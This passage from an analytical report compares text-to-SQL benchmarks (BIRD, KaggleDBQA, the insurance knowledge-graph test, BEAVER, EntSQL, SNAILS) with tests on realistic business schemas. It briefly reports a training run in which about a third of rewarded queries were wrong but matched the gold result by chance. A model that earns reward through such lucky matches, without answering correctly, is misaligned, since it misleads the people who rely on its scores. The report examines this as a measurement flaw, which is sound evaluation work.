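There is little direct evidence on whether memorised answers inflate current models' scores, but BIRD's leaderboard offers a hint. Its development set is public and its test set is hidden, so if memorised answers were inflating scores, systems should do better on the development set. On the July 2024 leaderboard, they nearly always did worse on it. GPT-4 scored 46.35 on the development set and 54.89 on the test set, and the leading system scored 67.21 and 71.83. This suggests that memorised answers were not the main reason for BIRD scores at the time.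 It doesn't rule out contamination, because the hidden questions may be easier or cleaner, and models could have seen the public databases that the hidden set draws on.

### Errors in both directions

Wrong queries that happen to return the right result also inflate scores. In a pilot training run at Thinking Machines, 32.8 percent of the queries that earned a reward for returning the right result were not equivalent to the gold query. One was supposed to find a customer's average spending per order but averaged the prices of single items instead. The results agreed because each of that customer's orders contained one item. Some of the 32.8 percent would fail only on data that could never occur in practice, so the share of harmful errors is probably lower.

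Systems with the same leaderboard score can therefore differ quite a lot in ability. The top score on BIRD is 82 percent. If 23 percent of the items are faulty, as the Google sample suggests, a system with that score that matches the reference answers to faulty items at CHESS's rate would be right on about 94 percent of the sound items. A system with the same score that has picked up the annotators' habits and matches 90 percent of the faulty items would be right on only about 80 percent of the sound ones. Lucky matches would lower both figures by an unknown amount.

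## What have small tests on realistic schemas found that public benchmarks missed?

Even a benchmark with a perfect answer key can poorly predict how well a model will query a business database if it leaves out what makes that database hard to query. Spider had readable column names, and its question writers could see the schema, so their questions often reused its wording. *KaggleDBQA* (Lee, Polozov and Richardson, 2021) is a small test with neither advantage.

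### Column names that nobody tidied up

Lee and colleagues randomly chose eight Kaggle databases that had documentation and a licence to republish, and kept the owners' column names. In a school finance database, total federal revenue is `t_fed_rev`, and another column is `c14`. Twenty people, who did not need to know SQL, wrote 400 questions, working from a description of each column instead of its name. The researchers wrote the gold queries. They set aside a third of the questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, because the systems of the time could not handle them. They used 185 of the remaining 272 for testing and 87 as training examples.

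The questions came out quite different from Spider's. In Spider's development set, 39 percent of the questions mention every column that the query filters on. In KaggleDBQA, 9 percent do. Two systems that had done well on Spider did badly on the new test:

| System | Spider (%) | KaggleDBQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL | 65.60 | 13.56 |
| EditSQL | 53.40 | 11.73 |

These scores measure exact match, which compares the parts of the generated query and the reference query instead of their results. Exact match can mark sound queries wrong, but that explains little of the fall in scores. When the researchers read 80 failures from their best system, they found only three sound queries.

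The obscure names also explain only part of the gap. Training RAT-SQL on examples from the test databases brought its score to 17.96 percent, and replacing the obscure names with readable ones raised it to 23.09 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions and from the queries, which were harder on average than Spider's. Database size can't explain it, because the databases averaged 2.25 tables, fewer than Spider's.

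One of the databases, about pesticide samples, has almost the same problem as the wholesaler's. Its `origin` column contains 1 for American samples, 2 for imported ones and 3 for unknown. When asked how many samples came from other countries, RAT-SQL used the `country` column. Once it had the column descriptions, it used `origin`. The descriptions and some training on the other databases in the test together brought its overall score to 26.77 percent.

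Both systems are purpose-built neural networks from an earlier generation, so their scores are only of historical interest. But the same kind of gap soon appeared in a much stronger model's scores.

### The insurance test

Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) tested GPT-4 on an insurance schema in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*. All three worked at data.world, a company whose products include knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph describes data as business concepts and the relationships between them, such as a policy and the agent who sold it. The researchers wanted to know whether GPT-4 would answer more accurately from such a description than from the database's own tables.

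The schema is an industry standard for property and casualty insurance, with 199 tables and 243 foreign keys. Sequeda and colleagues used 13 of the tables, which cover claims, policies, premiums and payments, and put a couple of invented rows in each. They sorted their 43 questions by whether the answer is a plain list or needs a calculation, and by whether it needs more than four tables.

In the SQL condition, GPT-4 received the definitions of the 13 tables, the question, and an instruction to return only a query. In the other condition, it received a description of the knowledge graph and wrote its query in SPARQL, a graph query language. Software from data.world then translated that query into SQL. The researchers repeated this many times over three weeks because GPT-4 did not always write the same query. Each question's score is the share of runs in which the result matched the gold query's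 result, ignoring the order of rows and columns.

| Kind of question | Example | SQL (%) | Knowledge graph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, up to four tables | All claims, with their numbers and their opening and closing dates | 25.5 | 71.1 |
| Calculation, up to four tables | Average time to settle a claim, for each policy | 37.4 | 66.9 |
| List, more than four tables | Payments and reserves for each claim | 0 | 35.7 |
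| Calculation, more than four tables | Total loss on each policy, which takes nine tables | 0 | 38.5 |
| All 43 questions | | 16.7 | 54.2 |

GPT-4's accuracy varied so much between questions that its 16.7 percent average is a poor estimate of its success rate on nearly every one of them. It never produced a correct SQL query for 27 of the 43 questions, but it got six right in at least 88 percent of runs. The number of tables was a good guide to which questions fell into each group.

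The overall score also depends on how many questions of each kind the test includes. Judging from how the four group scores combine, about 20 of the 43 questions need more than four tables. GPT-4 scored 0 on those questions, and its overall score would have been about 31 percent without them. A firm that knows roughly how often its managers ask questions that span many tables can estimate its own result from the group scores, but not from the overall score.

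Spider, with only about five tables per database, could hardly have revealed this weakness.

Surprisingly, GPT-4 did better on calculations than on lists. One likely reason is that a list can be marked wrong because of a single column. When asked for claim numbers, GPT-4 returned the internal `Claim_Identifier` instead of the requested number, which is in `company_claim_number`. The "calculation" label is also broad, covering any question that aggregates rows, including a simple count.

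### Weak points of the insurance test

Sequeda and colleagues had a commercial interest in the result. *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (Allemang and Sequeda, 2024), a follow-up on the same questions, states that the methods it tested are part of a data.world product. But the original team published the questions, data and gold queries, and several companies and researchers have rerun the test.

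The comparison favored the knowledge graph, whose description contained business knowledge that the SQL prompt lacked. The SQL prompt also had no column descriptions, sample rows or worked examples, and GPT-4 had no chance to correct a query that failed to run. Sequeda and colleagues acknowledge that one could call the result predictable for this reason. The 37.5-point difference therefore measures the value of extra context at least as much as the value of a graph.

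The test was also easier in some ways than querying a real insurer's database. All 13 tables fit in the prompt, so GPT-4 did not have to search for the right ones among 199. With only a couple of rows in each table, a wrong query had a good chance of returning the right result by luck. The questions also had no filters, such as a date range or a status. The manager's question about active customers last quarter needs both, so the test included no question like it.

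### What happened when others reran it

*Lucy* (2024) repeated the SQL condition with a GPT-4 version from January 2024 and got a similar result, with 9 questions right. Adding column descriptions to the prompt raised this to 13. *Lucy* also tested its own system, in which the same model first picks out the relevant tables. A constraint solver, a program that searches for a solution that obeys fixed rules, then works out how to join them, and the model writes its query on the combined table. This system got 30 of 43 questions right, or 70 percent, which is better than the original knowledge graph.

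The improvement came mainly from finding the right tables. On average, GPT-4's queries included 44 percent of the tables they needed, and Lucy's included 95 percent. Lucy had help from a description of how the tables fit together, but it still writes SQL. It must also have solved at least seven or so of the questions that need more than four tables, because only about 23 of the 43 questions need four or fewer. The two zeros in the original study came from GPT-4 with a bare prompt, and a better pipeline around the same model removed at least part of the problem.

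Allemang and Sequeda's follow-up improved the knowledge-graph side of the comparison by adding a program that checks each graph query against the rules of the business description. A typical mistake was to link a claim directly to a policy, when the description links it to the policy's coverage details first. The program reports the mistake to GPT-4, which rewrites the query. After three failed repairs, the system returns "unknown". Accuracy rose to 72.55 percent, with 8 percent unknown. For the two groups with more than four tables, it reached 76 and 61 percent. They describe the result as over four times the accuracy of working without a knowledge graph, but they compare it with the 2023 SQL score, which was measured without a checker or a second try.

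The most useful evidence on newer models comes from dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. In a semantic layer, people first define a firm's measures and how its tables connect. The model then only picks a measure and a way to group it, and software writes the SQL. dbt Labs first used the insurance questions in 2023, in *Semantic Layer as the Data Interface for LLMs*. Ganz and Perigaud (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, running each of 11 questions 20 times.

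| Model | Tables it worked with | Date | SQL accuracy on 11 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | November 2023 | 32.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original | March 2026 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Original | March 2026 | 64.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original plus three new ones | March 2026 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Original plus three new ones | March 2026 | 84.1 |

On the original tables, the newer models roughly halved the error rate, from 67 to 36 percent. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) confirms that these runs used the bare table definitions, as in 2023. The three new tables, which combine some of the original ones, brought a further gain of 20 to 25 points. Ganz and Perigaud asked a language model to create the fewest tables that would make all 11 questions answerable through the semantic layer, so the tables suit these questions unusually well.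 With these tables, the semantic layer scored 98.2 percent with Sonnet 4.6 and 100 percent with GPT-5.3 Codex.

The 11 questions all come from the group of calculations with up to four tables, which was GPT-4's best group in 2023. Comparing the 64.5 with the original 16.7 therefore doesn't show that the score has nearly quadrupled. Nobody seems to have published results for a 2026 model on the questions that need more than four tables.

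Strong models still failed a third of this short test, and the cause seems to be missing information more than weak reasoning. Ganz and Perigaud tried several levels of reasoning effort on eight of the 11 questions. Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Opus 4.6 both scored 62.5 percent at every level, which is what a model would score if it always got five of the eight right.

Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, identifies one gap in the table definitions, which never state the full path between a policy and the people involved in it, such as its holder. Four of the 11 questions depend on this connection. In the full schema, it runs through a table called Agreement, which is not among the 13 tables that Sequeda and colleagues kept. This part of the difficulty comes from how the researchers cut down the schema, although many real databases also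 have undeclared connections.

Muller-Molina's system, from the company Bodo, got all 220 runs right on the original tables in September 2026. The system works out in advance, from the data, how tables connect and what columns contain. Its language model then writes in a simpler language that software converts to SQL. The result shows that the missing connection could be recovered. It is weaker evidence of how the system would do elsewhere, because the questions and answers had been public for almost three years and a developer can easily tune a system to 11 questions.

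### The same systems on public and company questions

Companies often compare one system's score on their own test with a different system's score on a public leaderboard. Snowflake, a data warehouse company, compared GPT-4o's 51 percent on its internal questions with scores above 90 percent on Spider, but those scores came from other systems. Isolating the effect of the questions requires running the same system on both tests.

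In *CoeusBI* (2026), Lian, Li and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu tested five systems on BIRD's development set and on two sets of questions from Baidu's own business. The first set has 171 separate questions on 148 tables with 25,258 columns. The second has 144 questions in 62 short conversations, where a user might ask about video views and then ask for the change since last week.

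| System and model | BIRD (%) | Separate Baidu questions (%) | Baidu conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-SQL, QwenCoder-2504 | 73.3 | 42.7 | 28.5 |
| CoeusBI, DeepSeek-V3 | 71.4 | 86.5 | 83.3 |
| SiriusBI, QwenCoder-2504 | 69.0 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| MAC-SQL, DeepSeek-V3 | 60.1 | 59.1 | 43.8 |
| DIN-SQL, DeepSeek-V3 | 59.7 | 28.7 | 16.0 |

XiYan-SQL had the best score on BIRD but came second to last on both Baidu sets. MAC-SQL and DIN-SQL used the same model and nearly tied on BIRD, yet MAC-SQL scored twice as high on Baidu's separate questions. BIRD scores would have given a firm in Baidu's position very little help in choosing a system.

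The two tests used different graders, which affects comparisons across a row. The researchers graded BIRD by execution accuracy. On Baidu's questions, three database administrators reviewed every answer that failed this check, and it counted as correct if two of them agreed that it served the user's purpose. For example, a request for "interaction metrics" could reasonably return clicks and comments without all eight columns of the gold query. Because this grading is more lenient, XiYan-SQL's fall of 31 points probably understates the real difference, and CoeusBI's rise of 15 points comes partly from the grading.

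The comparison also favored CoeusBI. Lian and colleagues designed it for Baidu's data, with simplified tables and domain knowledge prepared in advance, while the systems it beat came from elsewhere. Some of those systems had only handled single questions before, so the conversations were particularly hard for them. Baidu's database, ClickHouse, also has its own dialect of SQL. XiYan-SQL's score rose from 42.7 to 49.1 percent when the researchers moved the separate questions to SQLite, the database system that BIRD uses. The dialect therefore accounts for about a fifth of its fall.

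*Lucy* reports a similar pair of results on a smaller scale. It tests GPT-4 and its own system on the insurance questions and on two of BIRD's databases.

| System | Insurance, 43 questions (%) | BIRD finance, 106 questions (%) | BIRD Formula 1, 174 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 | 44 | 39 |
| Lucy, using GPT-4 | 70 | 53 | 48 |

GPT-4 on its own did much worse on the insurance test than on BIRD, while Lucy did better. Faulty gold queries probably lower both systems' BIRD scores, especially in finance. Even so, a realistic schema isn't harder than a benchmark's for every system. The insurance test has one big difficulty, joining many tables, and a system that can do that scores well.

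Studies at Intel and Amazon are useful but don't report a public benchmark score for the same set-up. *Prompting Strategies for Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Bouattour, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 30 questions about data that Intel collects from users' computers. The researchers took the gold queries from logs of real work and had Intel's experts describe each one in words. The grader compared results but allowed small numerical differences. Even when given exactly the tables it needed, GPT-4.1 got 13 of the 30 questions right (43.3 percent). With column descriptions, worked examples and a program that sent malformed queries back for correction, it got 27 right (90.0 percent). Without a BIRD or Spider score for comparison, though, nobody can tell how large the gap was between Intel's test and the public benchmarks, or how much of it these additions closed.

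Amazon's numbers are even less comparable. Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi (2026), in *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL*, built a system that learns about a database from its query logs. On 35 internal questions, two engineers preferred its queries in 70 percent of cases and a simpler system's in 10 percent. This shows which system is better but not how accurate either one is. The public half of the study used BEAVER, a benchmark of company databases. Models score far lower on it than on Spider or BIRD, according to *BenchPress* (2025). The study's headline figure of 95.7 percent on BEAVER is the share of queries that ran without an error, whether or not the answer was right. On the BEAVER questions that had one clear answer, a language model judge preferred the human-written gold query in 65 percent of cases and the system's query in 26 percent.

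In 2026, the database company ClickHouse tested 28 models on 201 real questions from its staff's analytics tool, using a synthetic reconstruction of its data warehouse. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 76.6 percent. The nearest public score is from the earlier Fable 5, which scored in the mid-80s on BIRD. The comparison is rough because the questions, graders and model versions all differ, but it suggests that the gap for the strongest models is now closer to ten points than to the fifty that Lee and colleagues found in 2021.

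### Why a small test can find what a large one misses

Adding more questions to a benchmark does not help if it excludes the condition that causes trouble. Spider had over 10,000 questions but could not show how RAT-SQL would handle a column called `t_fed_rev`. Baidu's 62 conversations tested performance across a conversation, which BIRD's thousands of separate questions do not test. The wholesaler would learn more about how a model handles `cust_stat_cd` from one question about active customers than from another thousand questions with readable status codes.

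Small tests also miss some problems. The insurance test is good at exposing trouble with joins but can't show whether a model handles undocumented codes. A firm can fix that by adding a few questions, as long as it knows what is missing.

The other advantage of small tests is that someone can read every failure. In the insurance test, Sequeda and colleagues found that GPT-4 had invented columns, filtered on values that did not exist, and joined tables in ways that looked plausible but did not fit the schema. *Lucy* reports that most of its system's 13 failures came from questions that did not specify the output clearly or from unusual formulas for an average. In four cases the system had missed a table. These problems have different remedies, such as rewording the question, writing down the formula or improving the search for tables, and a developer cannot tell from an accuracy score which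 one to try. Reading every failure on BIRD is a research project in itself, as the audits of its answer key have shown.

In the Intel study, nine of GPT-4.1's 30 queries failed to run with the bare prompt. The correction program reduced this to five, but the number of right answers rose only from 13 to 14, because most of the repaired queries still gave wrong answers. A team that tracked only error messages would have thought the system had improved much more than it had.

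In InfoQ's *从AI 取数到智能分析* (2026) ("From AI data retrieval to intelligent analysis"), an engineer describes a text-to-SQL tool that one company's team built in under a week in 2024, encouraged by Spider scores of 85 to 91 percent. The tool scored below 40 on an internal set of fifty-odd deliberately simple questions. The team reviewed the failures and early users' complaints and found that the tool confused near-identical tables, lacked the firm's business rules and mixed up SQL dialects. They then rebuilt it to address those problems. The engineer also criticized the internal test, saying that the team would not have dared to give the business even a version tuned to score highly on it, because its questions were too far removed from what people actually asked.

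## Which features of business databases make models fail?

A team can explain a low score at one company by reading every failure, as the team in InfoQ's account did. Comparing causes more generally requires a test that records the right answer to each step in writing a query, as well as the query itself. One such test, BEAVER, had 203 questions when Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024) introduced it, and a 2026 edition has 9,128.

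The 2026 edition covers 812 tables from the private data warehouses of a university, a research laboratory and a housing facility. Only 254 of its queries come from records of real use. A language model drafted the rest from patterns in those 254, and experts checked the drafts.

### Five steps in one question

One BEAVER question asks about the top ten departments in the university's school of humanities, arts and social sciences, and about large rooms in the university's Stata building. Chen and colleagues use this question to divide the work of writing a query into five steps.

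| Step | What it involves in this question |
|---|---|
| Finding the tables | Picking `SIS_SUBJECT_CODE`, `SUBJECT_OFFERED_SUMMARY` and several others out of 97 |
| Finding the join keys | Matching `FCLT_ROOM_KEY` in the table of rooms to `MEET_PLACE` in the table of courses on offer |
| Mapping words to columns | Taking "rooms" to mean `FCLT_ROOM_KEY` and "Stata building" to mean `FCLT_BUILDING_KEY` |
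| Supplying domain knowledge | Knowing that Stata is building 32 |
| Breaking up the question | Writing one query on how subject units vary within each department and another on rooms with an area above 400, then joining the two |

The first three steps make up schema linking. In the wholesaler's database the join is easy, because both tables call the key `cust_id`. In the university's database the two column names have no word in common, though a person might guess the match from knowing that classes meet in rooms. *NIFT-SQL* (2026) notes that the release of BEAVER it used declares no foreign keys, so the schema does not record the match either. A model also has more chances to choose the wrong join, because the average BEAVER table has 9.8 possible join partners, compared with 2.5 in BIRD.

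Joins seem to be the hardest part of schema linking. Chen and colleagues scored each step by F1, which combines precision and recall. The agent ReFoRCE scored 70.1 for tables and 61.6 for columns, but 35.5 for join keys. The system that Akgül and colleagues built from query logs has a similar weakness. A language model judge compared it with a simpler system on BEAVER and rated its use of the schema better in 60 questions and worse in 17, but its joins better in 44 and worse in 55.

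Like the wholesaler's status R, Building 32 can't be inferred from the question. An agent could perhaps look up the building in a column of building names, but the wholesaler's database has no column that explains R.

### Scores on BEAVER

The best combination that Chen and colleagues tested, ReFoRCE with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, got 11.4 percent of the questions right, and ReFoRCE with GPT-5.2 got 10.8 percent. Averaged over seven models, ReFoRCE scored 9.5 percent and a plain prompt with a few worked examples scored 7.6 percent, so ReFoRCE's exploration and voting added about two percentage points. Two older pipelines, DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL, did worse than the plain prompt. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the pipelines' built-in examples, which suit Spider and BIRD.

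GPT-4o scored 0 on the 2024 edition of BEAVER, but 69.5 percent on Spider and 30.9 percent on BIRD in the same set-up. Much of the trouble began with the search program that chose ten tables for GPT-4o to use on each question. Those ten included every table it needed for only 15.3 percent of BEAVER questions, compared with 95.1 percent for BIRD and 99.9 percent for Spider. But even with exactly the right tables, GPT-4o scored only 2.1 percent on BEAVER, and adding the right columns raised that to 4.2 percent. The rise from 0 to 11.4 percent between the editions reflects better models, a better search program and different questions, but how much each contributed is unknown.

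All of these models are now out of date, so 11.4 percent is not a current limit. *NIFT-SQL*, from November 2026, still gives GPT-5.2's 10.8 percent as the state of the art. *Beyond the Harness*, from August 2026, also ran its BEAVER tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody seems to have published an execution accuracy on BEAVER for a model from late 2026.

Nobody seems to have audited BEAVER's gold queries. This matters because Jin and colleagues found faults in more than half of the items they checked in BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow. BEAVER's annotators included six administrators who work with these databases, which should prevent many misreadings of the schema. But its average gold query has 317 tokens, about eight times as many as BIRD's, which leaves more room for mistakes. Outsiders could check the 7,978 queries that BEAVER's project page lists as public.

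### Is BEAVER that much harder than Spider 2.0?

Chen and colleagues contrast ReFoRCE's 11.4 percent on BEAVER with its 62.9 percent on Spider 2.0, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The 62.9 percent matches ReFoRCE's leaderboard entry with o3, which they did not run on BEAVER. On BEAVER, a search program also chose the tables before ReFoRCE started, so any mistakes in that search carried over into ReFoRCE's work. Spider 2.0's grading is also more lenient, because BEAVER accepts only the result of one gold query.

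Developers have also had years to tune agents to Spider 2.0. Specialised agents now score above 90 percent on Spider 2.0-Snow, but they have no published BEAVER scores. Systems without such tuning make a fairer comparison. Claude 4 Sonnet solved about 26 percent of Spider 2.0-Snow using the benchmark's own basic agent, while its successor solved 11.4 percent of BEAVER using a better agent. On this comparison, BEAVER still looks at least twice as hard, though not five or six times as hard.

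The gap with the older benchmarks is much wider. *Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Akbaş, Nehrozoğlu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, with the same methods on three benchmarks. With the MAC-SQL pipeline, the model scored 74.0 percent on Spider, 53.5 percent on BIRD and 3.7 percent on 621 BEAVER questions. One member of the paper's team also helped make BEAVER.

### Giving the model part of the answer

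Such comparisons don't explain why BEAVER is hard, because its databases differ from BIRD's in many ways at once. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the models parts of the correct solution, called oracle hints, to measure how much difficulty with each part lowered their scores. The scores below are averages over the seven models.

| Hints supplied | ReFoRCE (%) | Plain prompt with examples (%) |
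|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Tables, join keys and columns | 18.9 | 17.0 |
| Those three, plus domain knowledge and the breakdown of the question | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The highest figure they give is 30.1 percent with all the hints, apparently for GPT-5.2, which had scored 10.8 without them.

Because the questions and models stayed the same, the hints must have caused the gains. Poor schema linking had made these systems miss about half of the questions they could otherwise have got right. Akbaş and colleagues found the same with their older model. Their four methods scored between 3.7 and 5.0 percent without hints and between 9.0 and 12.7 percent when given the right tables, columns and joins.

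The experiment can't show how much each of the three schema-linking hints helped, because the models received them together. The table hints also removed irrelevant tables from the prompt, and a shorter prompt may help by itself. The last seven points for ReFoRCE could come from the domain knowledge, the breakdown of the question, or both.

Akbaş and colleagues found that, with a plain prompt, the hints cut wrong-column failures from 34.9 to 11.3 percent of all questions, but many of the queries that no longer failed this way returned wrong results instead. The share of queries that ran and returned a wrong result rose from 38.8 to 53.1 percent, while correct answers rose only from 5.0 to 11.4 percent.

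Surprisingly, giving ReFoRCE the domain knowledge in BEAVER raised its F1 score for that step only from 20.4 to 27.1. Models may be ignoring the hints, but the measure is probably also too strict, because it checks whether a query applies the same conditions to the same columns as the gold query. In the Stata example, the domain fact places the number 32 in `BUILDINGS.BUILDING_KEY`, while the column mapping points to `FCLT_ROOMS.FCLT_BUILDING_KEY`. A correct query could use either column, but it would get credit only if it used the same one as the gold query.

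### Complex queries

Most of the failures that remain even with hints involve complex queries. The synthetic part of BEAVER allows a partial test of this, because its makers could vary two features separately. They made queries complex by placing queries inside other queries or by chaining several together. They made queries depend on domain knowledge by adding a condition such as a building's nickname. ReFoRCE's average scores, without hints, were:

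| | No domain knowledge (%) | Domain knowledge needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple query | Not tested | 32.0 |
| Complex query | 7.2 | 5.4 |

Among queries that need domain knowledge, models score almost 27 points lower on complex queries than on simple ones. Among complex queries, they score only 1.8 points lower on those that need domain knowledge, but their scores on the others were already low. Simple queries without domain knowledge served only as building blocks and are not in the test, so nobody can tell how much the need for domain knowledge lowers scores on otherwise easy queries, such as the wholesaler's question about active customers.

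As in the insurance test, the overall score depends on the mix of questions. Judging from how the scores combine, only about one in eight synthetic questions is simple. ReFoRCE averaged 8.2 percent on the real queries, which suggests that complex queries were also common in the logs and reports BEAVER drew on.

*SQLMorph* isolates one kind of complexity, the number of joins. Its program adds tables to BIRD's gold queries, and a language model rewrites each question to match. The paper compares four groups of 120 queries with one, two, three and four joins, keeping the number of conditions and output columns the same. Scores for all three systems, each running on GPT-4o, fell steadily as joins increased, to 15 percent or less at the higher join counts.

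Errors in the rewritten questions may explain some of that fall. The researchers read 58 rewritten questions from a related set and found problems in about a quarter of them: seven had changed the meaning, and another eight did not fully describe the new query. Failures on such questions are poor evidence that a model is weak.

The researchers also retested DIN-SQL, one of the three systems, on the cases where it had failed the expanded question. They put back the original question and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. DIN-SQL then got 55 percent of the cases right with one join, but only 24 percent with four. So the extra joins made the query harder to write, and they also filled the prompt with more tables and notes, which made even the original question harder.

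### What still goes wrong with every hint

Chen and colleagues also read 275 failed queries from runs in which the models had all five kinds of hints.

| Type of error | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and calculation | 46.8 | Filtering rows before adding them up, when the filter should apply to the totals |
| Schema linking | 35.2 | Using a join that drops rows without a match, when the question needs them |
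| Filters | 18.0 | Including all buildings when the question is about privately owned academic ones |

Nearly half of the structural errors involved grouping or sorting. Errors with functions, such as computing an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean, were the next most common. Models also often left out subtotals and grand totals, even when the hints had broken the question into parts.

These percentages don't measure how often each problem occurs in normal use. The models had already received the right tables, joins and columns, and without these hints schema linking would surely account for more of the failures. Even with them, it accounts for 35 percent, which is strange. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of tables and to names like `FCLT_ROOMS`, but a model told which table to use shouldn't need to interpret its name. The models may have failed to follow the hints,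 or the hints may have been incomplete.

Strict grading probably inflates the count of structural errors. One listed mistake is choosing the wrong variance function, but SQL has one function for a sample and another for a whole population, and a question that mentions only "the variance" doesn't specify which to use. Without an audit, nobody knows how many of the 275 failures come from this kind of ambiguity.

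### Business rules in documents

The domain knowledge in BEAVER is mostly short facts, such as a building's number. Company rules, such as how to adjust revenue when comparing two financial years, can be longer and harder to apply. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such rules in June 2026. Its 1,066 questions come from one company's logs and cover treasury, finance, human resources, business management, and union and Communist Party affairs. *EntSQL* reports that 96.0 percent of the questions need knowledge that neither the question nor the schema contains. That figure reflects how the questions were chosen and does not estimate how often business users ask such questions.

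Liao and colleagues gave eight systems the same questions in three ways: with the schema alone, with a document about the relevant business area, and with a short extract of the rules that matter. They also had experts write queries for a sample of 212 questions. The best system was the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Information supplied | Claude Code, all questions (%) | Claude Code, sample (%) | Experts, sample (%) |
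|---|---|---|---|
| Question and schema | 6.8 | 6.1 | 33.5 |
| With a document | 15.9 | 14.6 | 46.2 |
| With a short extract | 21.4 | 20.3 | 84.0 |

Only the information changed from row to row, so the results are experimental evidence that missing business knowledge causes failures. Both the agent and the experts did better with a short extract than with a document. The documents average only about 3,000 to 4,000 words, which current models can easily read in full. Picking out the rule that applies is harder, and it seems to be hard for people too, since the experts scored 46.2 percent.

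The gap in the last row is more surprising. Given the relevant rules, the experts solved 84 percent of the questions and Claude Code solved a fifth. The experts had lacked little besides knowledge of the rules, while the agent also had trouble turning a rule into SQL. The experts may have had an unfair advantage if they knew the company's habits from their work, such as which columns a report usually includes.

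Accuracy varied sharply by department. With the short extract, the eight systems averaged 30.4 percent in human resources, 20.2 percent in union and Party affairs, and 19.0 percent in business management. In finance they averaged 0.1 percent, or about three correct answers out of 2,808 across all eight.

Finance supplies a third of the questions and lowers the overall score. Without it, Claude Code's best score would rise from 21.4 to about 32 percent. The finance questions are solvable, however. The experts failed only 34 questions in their entire sample, which would have contained about 70 finance questions if it had the usual share. In that case, they solved at least half of the finance questions.

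Liao and colleagues attribute the near-zero score to long calculations and precise business reasoning. But 16 of the finance questions have fairly short gold queries, and the models failed almost all of those too. The failures could also come from a convention in the expected answers, such as a unit or a rounding rule, that the experts knew but no model followed. Translation from Chinese does not explain the score, because the models did just as badly on the original Chinese questions.

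The effect of documents also varied by department, with a large gain in treasury, hardly any gain in finance, business management or union and Party affairs, and a slight loss in human resources. A firm that plans to improve its text-to-SQL tool by attaching its manuals should therefore test the effect separately for each department.

The errors on EntSQL differ from those on BEAVER. Liao and colleagues sorted 982 failures by one model, Qwen 3.6 Max, and found that 54.6 percent had a wrong filter, such as a missing condition or an incorrect code. Leaving out the wholesaler's R would count as one of these. Another 14.4 percent covered the wrong period, unit or other range of data. Wrong filters made up only 18.0 percent of the BEAVER errors, but the models in that test had been given the facts that the filters depended on. EntSQL also selects questions that depend on rules, so errors in applying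 rules were bound to be common.

### Cryptic column names

Business databases are full of names like `SIS_SUBJECT_CODE` and `cust_stat_cd`. Lee and colleagues had already found that readable names improved an early system's score by about five points. Luoma and Kumar (2025), in *SNAILS*, ran a larger experiment on nine real databases with 503 questions. They sorted names into three levels:

| Level | Definition | Example |
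|---|---|---|
| Regular | Complete English words or common acronyms | `vegetation_height` |
| Low | Abbreviations that an outsider can usually work out | `VegHeight` |
| Least | Meaning unclear without documentation | `VgHt` |

They then prepared versions of each database description with all the names at one level. After a model wrote a query with the altered names, a program changed the names back and ran the query on the original database. The data, the questions and the gold queries stayed the same, so any difference in results came from the names.

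The main measure was recall, here the share of the gold query's tables and columns that also appear in the model's query. The least readable names lowered recall by about 20 percent in every model. The difference between full words and recognisable abbreviations was smaller, which is fairly good news for the wholesaler, because most people could work out that `cust_stat_cd` is a customer status code.

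More readable names also improved execution accuracy on databases whose original names were poor, but not on those whose names were already clear. The stronger models were less sensitive to the wording of names. All the models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now out of date.

Luoma and Kumar separately measured the correlation between the share of least readable names in a query and the query's accuracy. Kendall's tau, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and −1 when one always falls as the other rises, ranged from −0.15 to −0.22. This correlation is weak, and it could partly reflect other problems in databases with bad names. The renaming experiment is better evidence because it rules those problems out.

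Other experiments also find that abbreviated names lower scores, but by different amounts. *NameGuess* (2023) reports that they cut a text-to-SQL score from 66.63 to 56.09 percent. *SQLMorph* abbreviated the names in BIRD's databases and retested each system on the questions it had previously got right. CHESS lost 6.7 percent of its correct answers, MAC-SQL 9.7 percent and DIN-SQL 23.4 percent. Because the retest included only those questions, scores could not rise, and some of the loss is probably ordinary variation between runs.

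Artificial abbreviations can also be harder to expand than real ones. *Columbo* (2025), which tests ways to expand column names, found that many of the machine-made abbreviations in an existing test set looked unrealistic and that a language model often could not expand them. Luoma and Kumar's abbreviations also came largely from a language model, so their 20 percent figure may be somewhat too high for names that people chose.

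### When the names mean nothing at all

A November 2026 experiment with a newer model suggests that bad names do little harm if the model can look up what they refer to. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced every table and column name in 30 databases with a random code, such as `c_06e4c`. Their agent uses a semantic layer, so it first reads a list of business terms with descriptions. In one condition, it could look up the table and column behind each term, while in another it had to guess the real names from the terms. The scores below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 135 questions from Spider 2.0-lite, averaged over three runs.

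| | Original names (%) | Random codes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With a lookup | 88.4 | 87.4 |
| Without a lookup | 76.8 | 22.2 |

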